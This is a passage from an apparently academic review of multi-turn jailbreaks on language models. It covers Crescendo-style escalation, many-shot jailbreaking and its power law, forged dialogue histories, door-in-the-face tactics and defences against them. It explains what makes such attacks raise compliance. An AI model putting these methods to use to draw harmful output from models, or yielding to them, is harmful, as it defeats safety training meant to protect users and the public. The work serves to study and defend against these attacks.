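The middle column is the best evidence for earned trust in this literature. After low-malice questions with no escalation, success rates were 46% to 100%. Subtracting the reported gains gives starting rates of zero for Llama-3 and 2% for Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier questions seem to have made a very large difference. However, low malice is not the same as harmless, and the experiment did not test entirely innocent questions. A model that was only continuing its own pattern of answering, as in many-shot jailbreaking, might produce the same numbers.

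Mild questions never did better than increasingly malicious ones, and on two models they did much worse. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 target requests per model. With samples that small, the differences of four to ten points could be chance, but the gaps of 36 points on Llama-3 and 24 on Gemma-2-9B probably are not. On those two models, escalation must have an effect that a better conduct record does not. Perhaps each request looks modest beside the last one, or the model has already answered something very similar.

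On the two Vicuna models, by contrast, escalation did only as well as repetition, although Li and colleagues describe rising malice as the strongest version across all models. The random order did far worse on these two models, even though it drew on the same range of questions as the rising order. An early malicious question may have counted against the user, which would be a real effect of reputation, but it is equally possible that an early refusal led to more refusals. The pattern is not general, since the random order did better than the mild questions on Gemma-2-9B. All seven models are old and mostly small, and current ones may react differently.

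### Context that makes a request look harmless

As with the question about a drug's maximum dose, earlier turns can change what a request seems to mean without making the user seem more honest.

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for such a change inside Llama-3-8B and its hardened version. They first trained a classifier on the models' internal activity during 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single exchanges. It classified new examples with more than 99% accuracy. They then took five conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded and gave the models the final, harmful answer from each, varying how much of the earlier conversation preceded it.

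As the input included more turns, the classifier generally labelled a smaller share of the answer as harmful. In most conversations, the share dropped sharply once the input included one earlier exchange. When a direct request replaced the conversation, the classifier labelled much more of the same answer as harmful. The answer never changed, so the difference must come from the text before it.

The team also put the whole history, including the model's replies, into a single user message. This made almost no difference to the classifier's results, and the models generally still gave the harmful answer. In this version the user had only supplied text that looked like a conversation, so there was no real series of requests that the model had granted. This suggests that the content of the lead-up matters more than who produced it, though a model might also treat a pasted dialogue as a record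 of the user's conduct. The experiments with role labels showed that some models hardly distinguish the user's words from their own.

In another variation, the researchers prevented the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier replies. The classifier then rated the answer as more harmful in some conversations, while in others the rating barely changed. Where it barely changed, the user's messages were probably the main influence on the answer, but it is unclear whether they worked by establishing a subject or by making the user seem honest.

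The evidence is limited to five successful conversations with two versions of one small model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have detected something other than harmfulness. The classifier also measured how the models represented the answer, not the user. A model might represent an answer as harmless because the context made the answer look like history or fiction, or because the model had come to represent the user as well-meaning. The experiment supports the first explanation somewhat more but does not rule out the second.

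### Separating the user from the conversation

Comparing success rates across conversation lengths is an unreliable way to detect earned trust, because the result depends on how the attack decides when to stop. In the Crescendo conversations of *PsychoPass* (2026), successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack lasted the full eight. Long conversations therefore look less dangerous because the attacker stops after succeeding. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its conversations of two to six turns have an advantage over single-message attacks with the same harmful goals, and that advantage grows with the number of turns. But longer conversations contain more context and more replies from the model as well as more good conduct, and any of these could explain the increase.

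Trust in a particular person is difficult to isolate because the user who behaves well early on also sets the context and makes the final request. Psychologists addressed the same difficulty by changing the person who makes the second request. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) followed a small request with a larger one, made by either the same person or a different one, either immediately or two days later. In three of the four conditions, participants were more likely to agree than people who received only the large request. At least one of those three involved a new person, with whom participants had not already cooperated, so some of the human effect does not depend on trust in the requester.

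An equivalent experiment with a language model would keep the earlier turns but attribute the last request to someone else. None of these escalation studies did that. They show that a gradual lead-up can greatly increase compliance and that extra attempts alone do not explain the increase, but not how much of it depends on the user's own good record.

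## The view that models continue the pattern of their own earlier answers

As a user's requests escalate, the record of the assistant's behavior usually grows along with the record of the user's. A model might comply with the harmful request because it is continuing the pattern of its own earlier answers, regardless of how the user has behaved.

### Learning from examples in the input

Models can pick up a task from examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and first demonstrated it in GPT-3. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, give the example of a list of English words paired with their French translations. A model given this list will translate the next English word. Providing examples also improves summaries and arithmetic, and works for tasks an experimenter has just invented.

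The examples can also show the model how to behave. If the input contains a dialogue in which the assistant answers every question in rhyme, the model will probably rhyme too. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this tendency to undo safety training.

### The power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled the input with a forged history in which an assistant answered a series of harmful questions, then added a final harmful question. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently got it to answer. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to get malevolent answers from all five models compared, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

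The team measured the effect with the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. It is zero if the model is certain to give that answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. This measure registers changes even when the answer is still too rare to appear in a sample. After n examples, its average followed the formula

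C·n^(−α) + K

where C sets the starting height, α sets how fast the value falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that it never goes below. Mathematicians call this a power law.

Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the part above the floor by 2^(−α). As an illustration, if C is 4, α is 0.5, K is zero and the harmful answer is a single word, one example gives a negative log-likelihood of 4, or a probability of about 2%. Two examples give 2.83, or 6%. With 128 examples the probability is 70%, and with 256 it is 78%. Both doublings cut the negative log-likelihood by 29%, although they change the probability by different amounts.

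Anil and colleagues found power laws on harmless tasks too, including trivia and logic questions, so the attack probably relies on ordinary in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples. Examples from one narrow topic did not carry over to harmful questions on a different topic, but a broad mix of other topics worked about as well as examples on the same topic as the question. The models therefore seem to have learned something more general than how to answer one kind of question.

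Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The table shows the share of its answers that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged inappropriate.

| Test set | No examples | 4 examples | Most examples that fitted (28 or 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 5% | 4% | 44% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 1% | 6% | 29% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 1% | 3% | 21% |
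| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96% |

### A bad record for the user

The record that matters in these inputs is the assistant's own record of complying with harmful requests. The user's record is a reason to refuse. In the earlier illustration, a second telling request would raise the probability of an attacker from 67% to above 99%, so a user who has made 200 harmful requests has given every reason to refuse the next one. Compliance rises as the examples accumulate, so it cannot be caused by trust earned through good conduct, which would make it fall.

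In the insult tests, the user asks harmless questions and the forged assistant replies are insults. The user has a good record, but trusting the user would give the model no reason to insult them. In both kinds of test, the model's behaviour follows the assistant's earlier turns, whether the user has behaved well or badly.

Any experiment in which the assistant answers along the way, including the earlier one with low-malice questions, must therefore allow for the assistant imitating its own earlier answers. This imitation can be strong enough to outweigh an awful conduct record. The finding does not refute earned trust in other conversations.

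But this kind of imitation seems to need too many examples to explain escalation by itself. On the three sets of harmful questions, four examples of outright harmful compliance made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B. Crescendo often succeeds within a few turns, and it worked more often than not on the similar Llama-3-8B. Its turns stay close to the final request, whereas the many-shot examples are unrelated questions in random order. Perhaps one closely related answer has as much effect as dozens of unrelated ones. Otherwise, something besides imitation must contribute to escalation.

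### Examples as evidence about the assistant

One explanation for the imitation is that the model uses the examples as evidence of what kind of text it is continuing. Models are trained on dialogues with both careful and reckless speakers, and predicting the next turn well requires inferring which kind is speaking. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe this as Bayesian updating. The model starts with a prior probability for each possible task, and each example shifts probability towards the tasks that make that example likely.

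Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply the idea to jailbreaks. They assume that a model has a safe and a harmful mode of answering, and that safety training makes the harmful mode improbable without removing it. The update is then

log-odds of the harmful mode after the examples = log-odds before + sum of log[P(example | harmful mode)/P(example | safe mode)]

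Each example of harmful compliance raises the probability that the assistant is in a harmful mode, and each example of safe behaviour lowers it. The calculation is the same as for a source's endorsement, except that the uncertainty is about the assistant rather than the user. Suppose the harmful mode has a starting probability of 1% and each harmful example is twice as likely under it as otherwise. The probability rises to 7% after three harmful examples, 56% after seven and 99% after fourteen.

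These figures rise much faster than the real curves. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by making the evidence from N examples grow as N^(1 − d), where d is a discount between 0 and 1. With d at 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice the evidence. In the illustration, the harmful mode would then overtake the safe one after about 44 examples instead of seven. Some discount is reasonable, since examples of the same behaviour are not independent evidence.

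Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 examples and yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. They also edited the model's internal activity in the direction associated with each trait. As the Bayesian account predicts, these edits acted like a different prior, so the model needed more or fewer examples to reach the same point. For edit strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. The formula also predicted well how many examples it would take to switch the model's behaviour.

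Zhang and colleagues tested seven recent models that accept both text and images, varying the number of harmful examples. These are the success rates of their text attacks on three of the models.

| Harmful examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| 4 | 29% | 38% | 44% |
| 8 | 36% | 40% | 53% |
| 12 | 47% | 51% | 62% |

The examples contained adversarial alterations, so unaltered ones might have a weaker effect. With eight examples, the success rate also rose as the share of harmful ones increased. For GPT-5.4, it went from 12% when a quarter were harmful to 36% when all were. When the examples were spread over separate conversation turns, success rates for Qwen3-VL-8B were slightly lower but followed the same upward trend.

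A rising success rate is a weak test, because nearly any account of in-context learning predicts one. The size of each increase is more informative. GPT-5.4's log-odds of a harmful answer rose by 1.2 with the first four examples but by only 0.8 with the next eight. If success rates are a fair guide to the model's belief, this fits Bigelow's account, which discounts later examples, better than one in which every example counts equally.

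Arora and colleagues found that their Bayesian formula described the learning curves of seven instruction-tuned models about as well as formulas with no Bayesian basis, including the power law. They conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning but does not establish it.

Their formula helps explain a result about safety training. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought that behaviour back. Anil and colleagues had similarly found that safety training raised the power law's starting height, C, but left its slope largely unchanged. In the illustration above, doubling C would only mean an attacker needed four times as many examples for the same result.

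On the Bayesian account, a model that complies with a many-shot jailbreak has reasonably inferred how the transcript is likely to continue and acted on that inference, rather than over-trusted the user. But whether an assistant should grant a harmful request does not depend on whether it granted the last one.

### Examples as temporary training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Fine-tuning, which is additional training that changes a model's parameters, is known to weaken refusals when it uses harmful answers. Chen and colleagues argue that reading harmful examples has a similar effect for the length of one reply. The parameters don't change, but the internal activity on the final question shifts as if the model had just taken small training steps on those examples.

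They looked for this shift in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B by recording the models' activity on one fixed harmful question after different numbers of examples. After one example, the activity resembled that on harmful questions in general. It moved progressively closer to the activity on harmless questions after two, four and eight examples, and lay among it after sixteen.

The gradual drift is evidence that the examples change how the model represents the question. It doesn't favour temporary training over Bayesian updating, because a belief updated step by step could produce the same drift. The mathematical argument is also less conclusive than Chen and colleagues suggest. They define the shifted activity as the result of a training step, which assumes much of what they want to show. Their formula also averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so it doesn't explain why a hundred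 similar examples have a larger effect than ten unless the step size grows with the number of examples.

Their defence adds one fixed example of a harmful question and a refusal after the attacker's final question. With 32 harmful examples in the input, this cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2%. Putting the same refusal in the middle of the harmful examples cut the rate only to 42.5%, and putting it at the beginning cut it only to 58%.

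A simple Bayesian learner would treat the refusal as one piece of evidence against 32, and its position would not matter. Chen and colleagues attribute the single example's strength to safety training, which they say has made refusals produce an unusually large corrective step. The effect of position suggests a simpler explanation, that the model gives extra weight to whatever it read last. The same appended example hardly increased the model's refusals of harmless requests, so it isn't just repeating the refusal.

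Position has complicated effects in other tasks too. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it normally answers correctly, along with a note naming a wrong option. The note alone caused errors on 22% of questions when it came just before the answer and 11% when it came in the system message at the start. But a note with a false argument attached caused more errors when it came before the question (67%) than after the options (40%). So neither a simple count of evidence nor a preference for recent text explains all of these results.

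### How far the defences work

Developers could limit input length, but that would also rule out long documents and conversations. Most research has therefore focused on training the model to resist the examples or changing the input before the model answers.

Anil and colleagues tried training on many-shot attacks followed by proper responses. This made harmful answers less likely when there were no examples, but adding examples still raised the probability of harmful answers at about the same rate. Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result by including attacks with the usual role markers and attacks with made-up ones, which an attacker may use if the operator removes the real markers from a user's text. After this training, the power law was much flatter and in some tests disappeared. Even with as many examples as would fit, at most 4% of the answers were inappropriate.

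Retraining had modest drawbacks. The retrained model refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn a new task from examples. However, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared replies from ordinary conversations, it chose the original model's 53% of the time and the retrained model's 22%. The experiment also used a small model with room for only 48 examples, while Anil and colleagues tested hundreds on larger models. The flat slope up to 48 examples is encouraging, but it may not stay flat up to 500.

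Changing the input requires no training. In Anil and colleagues' tests, a written warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Examples of refusals at the beginning cut it only to 54%, which agrees with the weak effect that Chen and colleagues found for that position. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warning affected ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues measured whether their appended refusal made models refuse harmless requests. With it, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests in one test, up from 9.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate in another test rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores on general tasks fell by less than one point. The plain many-shot attack was already weak on the larger models in this study, with success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The appended refusal lowered both rates to between 4% and 5%.

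Zhang and colleagues' method adds safe examples only when a separate detector rates the input as moderately risky, and refuses when the risk is high. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this reduced the success rate of text attacks from 53% to 24%, while the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 72.1 to 71.5. Adding safe examples to every input worked less well, with an attack success rate of 36% and an average score of 70.3.

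Safe examples can also interfere with other instructions. According to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), these examples made defensive prompts that assign the model a role up to 4.3% more effective, but made those that describe its task up to 21.2% less effective.

### Whether the answers must be the model's own

The pattern view is usually stated as a claim about the model's own earlier answers, but there is little evidence that the answers must be its own. Anil and colleagues swapped the role labels in the insult test, so that the insults appeared under the user's label and the questions under the assistant's. The slope of the power law hardly changed, and the attack seemed to become slightly more effective.

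Ackerman and Panickssery found that labels mattered more. When they replaced the real labels with made-up ones, the attack almost stopped working on all three sets of harmful questions, though the model still gave many insults. They suspect the model was too small to make sense of the unfamiliar labels. The real assistant label may also make the examples more effective.

Imitation also affects whether models answer correctly. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the input of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply. Performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. When the assistant's mistake appeared five times instead of once, performance fell by at least another 14%. In these conversations, the user asked the same question again without saying whether the last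 answer was right, which might lead a person to doubt that answer. Repeating an answer adds no independent evidence, so the models gave the assistant's record more weight than it deserved.

Ni tested ownership more directly, on questions that Qwen3.5-27B answers correctly only some of the time. When the input repeated the model's correct reasoning and answer, a later note naming a wrong option did much less damage. The protection was similar whether the repeated text appeared as the model's own turn or as another participant's solution. When the input repeated a wrong answer, a bare note naming the right option corrected only 23% of the errors, compared with 80% without the repetition. A test of one model on one kind of question is not conclusive, but the content of the earlier answer seems to have mattered more here than who appeared to have written it.

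To find evidence against the pattern view, researchers would have to test whether it matters who is asking. They could change the requester, as psychologists have done, while keeping every assistant turn the same. A model that only continues the pattern of its earlier answers should then comply equally often with the familiar user and a newcomer. If it complies more often with the familiar user, the pattern cannot be the whole explanation.

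Even then, a newcomer makes the last turn less similar to the earlier ones, and imitation weakens when a request differs too much from the examples. Imitation could therefore still explain a lower rate for every newcomer. It would be much harder for imitation to explain a gap between the two speakers that depended on how well the familiar user had behaved, while the assistant's replies stayed the same.

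## Do harmless turns by themselves raise compliance?

Testing a doubtful request after only harmless exchanges separates the explanations better than escalation does. If good conduct earns trust, a model should comply more often after those exchanges than when it receives the same request directly. Compliance should also rise if the model imitates its own earlier answers and picks up a general habit of answering. If it picks up something narrower, such as answering harmful questions, harmless turns should make little difference. They should make no difference to a model that ignores track records. Several experiments published in 2026 found that compliance fell, which none of these views predicts in its simple form.

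### One harmless question

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides the most direct test. It gave nine commercial models 60 requests for an unfavourable opinion about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Claude Opus 5 had refused each request at least once in four tries.

In one condition, the conversation contained only the request. In another, the user first asked a neutral question about the same kind of institution, such as what services advertising agencies offer, and the model answered it. In a third, the user first made a much larger version of the request, which the model usually refused. Each model received every request ten times in each condition. Two models from other companies classified the final answers, and an answer counted as compliance only if both classified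 it that way.

| Model | Direct request | After a harmless question | After a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
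| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant on seven of them. Compliance on the other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, was already too low to fall much.

However, this is a poor test of earned trust. An opinion about advertising agencies endangers nobody, so whether to give one depends little on the user's honesty. One harmless question is also too short a record to change a reasonable listener's behaviour much, and a larger effect could easily mask a small effect of trust.

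That larger effect may come from the factual tone of the first exchange. Two AI coders read the models' direct refusals without seeing any other results. For 53 of the 60 requests, both judged that the model had declined because it lacked the knowledge to answer, not because it considered the request wrong. After a careful factual answer, a guess about which agency is worst may seem more out of place. If so, the model is continuing the factual caution of its earlier answer. Jordan did not test this explanation.

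The drop also disappeared when the requests changed. In a second experiment, six of the models received requests from public test sets that they had sometimes refused and sometimes granted. Most refused requests in those test sets asked for something usable, such as instructions or a message to send. Judging by the reported differences, a harmless question changed compliance by between −3 and +5 points on the five models with at least 30 such requests. Each model answered each request only once per condition, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction. But there was no sign of a large increase, and these requests are closer to the ones that matter for safety.

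The results for GPT-5 mini can be compared with those of Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, who had tested the same fixed version of the model. In their commitment experiment, one earlier exchange raised the share of requests that it did not refuse from 33% to 66%. In Jordan's experiment, one earlier exchange lowered its compliance from 46% to 11.5%. The experiments used different scoring and requests, but they also differed in the first exchange. Meincke and colleagues used an easier version of the objectionable request, while Jordan used a question that nobody would refuse. Answering an earlier question is evidently not enough to raise compliance, and how that question relates to the next request seems to matter a great deal.

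### Asking for too much first

In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. Robert Cialdini and colleagues published the original field experiment in 1975. In it, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 17% of those who received only the smaller one. A direct replication in 2021 also found the effect. Across many experiments the effect is small, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15. One explanation is that people feel they should return a concession, though psychologists still disagree about this.

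The larger requests in Jordan's study were unreasonable. The user asked for a ranking of every institution of its kind, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and a statement that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. These requests raised compliance with the smaller request by 14 to 37 points on four Anthropic models. They lowered it by 16 to 23 points on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no significant difference on the other two models.

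All nine models complied at least slightly more often with a user who had just demanded insults than with one who had asked a polite factual question. If good conduct earned trust, the models would have complied more often with the polite user, who had the better record. The result also fits poorly with the simple view that a model will repeat whatever it just did, whether that was answering or refusing.

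Jordan also tested whether first refusing a request on an unrelated topic raises compliance. It rose by 17 points on Opus 5 and 11 on Opus 4.5, but fell by 12 to 31 points on five other models. On every model, the related refusal led to more compliance than the unrelated one, though the smallest difference was 0.7 points, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. So something about retreating from a request raises compliance, while the effect of having just refused varies by model.

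Based only on the models' behaviour, Jordan suggests that models stay consistent with what they have already refused. A model that has declined to call a ranking objectively correct can still offer a hedged personal choice without contradicting itself. But if it has refused to write a set of instructions, writing a shorter set would contradict that refusal. This would explain why no model's compliance rose significantly on the requests from public test sets, where Opus 5's fell by 13 points.

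Opus 5 refused the larger request outright in only 57.5% of the conversations and often supplied part of the ranking, although its gain remained large when the analysis covered only outright refusals. None of the 5,400 replies to the smaller request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there is no sign that the models with lower compliance had recognised one. Changing what the user wanted affected compliance far more than anything earlier in the conversation. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them on every try.

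### Harmless examples mixed with harmful ones

A single earlier question is a poor test of how a long record affects a model. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) placed up to 128 forged exchanges before one of 1,404 plainly harmful test requests. The harmless exchanges showed an assistant helping with an ordinary request, and the harmful ones showed it helping with a request it should have refused.

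Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses about what a model learns from such a conversation. Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns that the assistant complies, so only the total number of exchanges matters, whether they are harmless or harmful. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, the model learns nothing from harmless exchanges, because it would have helped with those requests anyway. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds have an effect, but the effects can differ, so harmless exchanges might either amplify or dilute compliance with harmful requests.

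The first test held the total number of exchanges fixed and varied the share that were harmful from none to all. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, whereas it would have stayed level if only the total mattered. On GPT-OSS 20B, it stayed low throughout, with small but significant differences in the longer conversations. This is evidence against the idea that these models mainly pick up a general habit of answering. The same trends appeared when the harmless requests merely sounded dangerous, and when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful ones with a similar sentence structure, so differences in topic and length don't explain the result.

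The second test held the number of harmful exchanges at 8, 16 or 32 and added different numbers of harmless ones. Dai and Patel then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(H + 1) + β₂·log(B + 1)

Here H is the number of harmful exchanges and B is the number of harmless ones. Harmless exchanges raise compliance if the coefficient β₂ is positive, lower it if β₂ is negative, and have no effect if β₂ is zero. Adding B harmless exchanges to a conversation that had none multiplies the odds of compliance by (B + 1)^β₂, assuming natural logarithms. The last column gives this multiplier for 32 harmless exchanges.

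| Model | β₂ | Effect of 32 harmless exchanges on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.20 | × 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.01 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.03 | × 1.12 |

If Llama would otherwise comply half the time, 32 harmless exchanges would lower that to about 35%. The same number of exchanges would raise GPT-OSS's compliance from 50% to only 53%. The analysis covers about 42,000 answers, so even an effect this small can be statistically significant.

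Llama complied with 34% of the harmful requests when it received them directly. After 48 harmless exchanges and then 16 harmful ones, its rate was about ten points lower, even though the forged assistant had never refused anything. A model that was continuing a habit of answering would have become more compliant. Dai and Patel think the harmless exchanges remind the model of its role as a helpful and harmless assistant. In Bayesian terms, a conversation full of ordinary requests may be evidence that the assistant is an ordinary, careful one. That evidence would have to come from the requests themselves, because a careful assistant and a reckless one would both have answered them.

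OLMo's developers publish versions from different stages of training, which gives some idea of where the effect comes from. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, β₂ was +0.09, so thirty-two harmless exchanges would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by 1.38. The next stage was preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After that, β₂ was −0.01 and no longer significant, and it stayed there with further training. So harmless exchanges did make OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests at an early stage, and later training removed the tendency. This is one model family, and GPT-OSS shows that a finished model can keep a trace of amplification.

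The order of the exchanges also mattered. With 32 of each kind, harmful exchanges had the most effect when they came last. Compliance was then higher than when they came first, by 35 points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. With 48 harmless exchanges and 16 harmful ones, Gemma complied 51% of the time if the harmful ones came last and 22% to 32% of the time in the other orders, compared with 22% for direct requests. A few harmful exchanges can evidently lose most of their effect if harmless ones follow them.

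Escalation puts harmless turns first and troubling ones just before the final request, which is the order that worked best. This may partly explain why rising malice raised compliance so much in the experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues. Their low-malice questions also raised compliance a great deal. Dai and Patel's results make earned trust a less likely explanation for that, because harmless questions had no such effect on most of the models they tested.

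However, every conversation in the regression also contained at least eight harmful requests, which by default came right before the final request, so the regression does not test a purely good record. A listener who judged the user by conduct would have lost confidence by then, regardless of any earlier harmless exchanges. A model might still trust a user whose earlier requests were all harmless.

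Models can also imitate only part of the earlier answers. Dai and Patel began every forged answer with the same neutral word, and Llama copied that word in 87% of its refusals, continuing the format of the earlier answers but not their compliance. Gemma hardly ever copied a set opening when it refused.

### Forged refusals and acceptances

In the experiments so far, a harmless exchange adds both a user request and an assistant reply. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) changed only the reply in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. Their test, 3R-Bench, uses 150 real questions about computer security from a public forum. Fifty are clearly harmless, fifty are high-risk and fifty are ambiguous, meaning that the answer could help an attacker as well as a defender, or that it is unclear whether the person asking has permission.

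For the ambiguous questions, Yang and colleagues wrote a fake history in which the user had already asked the same question twice and the assistant had either refused or answered both times. The user then asked once more. Across the eight models, compliance was 75.3% for the direct request, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances.

| Model | Direct request | After forged refusals | After forged acceptances |
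|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 74% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 48% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 40% | 72% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 50% | 88% |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 38% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 96% | 92% | 100% |

The user's messages are identical in the last two columns, so the 23-point gap between the averages must come from the assistant's replies. This gap is some of the best evidence that a model follows its own apparent precedent, though the replies may also affect how the user comes across, since repeating a question looks pushier after two refusals than after two answers. The refusals lowered compliance on every model, and the acceptances raised it on seven. Sonnet 4.6 complied much less often after the acceptances, perhaps because asking again for something already received twice is odd.

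The rise in compliance after acceptances is less certain than the fall after refusals. Yang and colleagues ran 20 requests three times each on five models. Compliance was 93.0% when the request was made directly, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances. The high direct rate left little room for an increase. In another repeat, with ten requests and all eight models, acceptances raised compliance by 9 or 10 percentage points.

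Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller control with a history closer to a record of harmless conduct, since asking for the same thing three times hardly counts as one. For 20 ambiguous requests, they compared the two histories above with one in which the assistant had helped with an unrelated password reset. The forged answers were about the same length in all three. The eight models complied in 67 of 160 cases after refusals, 108 after the unrelated help and 123 after help with the same request.

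The control compares the three histories only with each other and gives no rate for the direct request, so it can't show whether the increase from 67 to 108 came from the password history raising compliance or only from the refusals lowering it. The main experiment supports the second explanation, since refusals had about three times as large an effect there as acceptances. The further increase from 108 to 123 suggests that precedent has more effect when it concerns the same task.

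Yang and colleagues also tested a lead-up that resembles escalation. For 75 questions from all three groups, they forged a dialogue that explained the task, considered whether it was feasible and produced a limited demonstration. The user then said the demonstration had been reviewed and asked for another. Compliance fell from 74.2% with the direct request to 57.2% with the lead-up. Even for clearly harmless questions, it fell from 199 to 180 out of 200.

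Six models complied less often in the dialogues than with direct requests. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest drop, from 67 of 75 requests to 20. GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol complied more often in the dialogues, but much of their gain came from 29 direct requests that the provider's filter had blocked before the model could reply. The filter blocked nothing in the dialogues. Excluding the blocked requests, overall compliance fell from 78% to 58%.

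Among answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. Some of the refusals may therefore have been responses to the earlier steps taken together. This evidence is only suggestive, because the search for such references was simple and came after the experiment. The last message also asked for a second demonstration rather than an answer to the original question, and models may refuse such a request more often regardless of what comes before it.

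These results are compatible with the success of Crescendo because the dialogue here was fixed in advance, and nobody adapted it to the replies or tried again after a failure. A gradual approach can make a model more cautious on average and still give a determined attacker more ways to succeed.

### Long input without a track record

The length of a conversation might weaken refusals even if the text doesn't show anyone's track record. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, hid a plainly harmful request among up to 64,000 tokens (roughly 50,000 words) of other material. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses fell from 100% with no added material to 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000.

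Much of that small decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, whose share fell to 72% and then 55%. The other fourteen models averaged about 97% at the longest length. Most of these models still resisted an explicit harmful request deep inside a long text. However, the request was part of the text, and the user's final message was neutral. This differs from a user making a harmful request after a long chat.

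Results for AI agents were less consistent. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks that required tools, and padded them with as much as 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper gives two final rates: about 10% in the abstract and half the starting rate in the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

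These changes are hard to interpret as changes in caution, because the models also became worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that can't follow its task may produce something that looks like a refusal, or fail to refuse because it can no longer identify what the user wanted. Hadeliya and colleagues themselves suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals.

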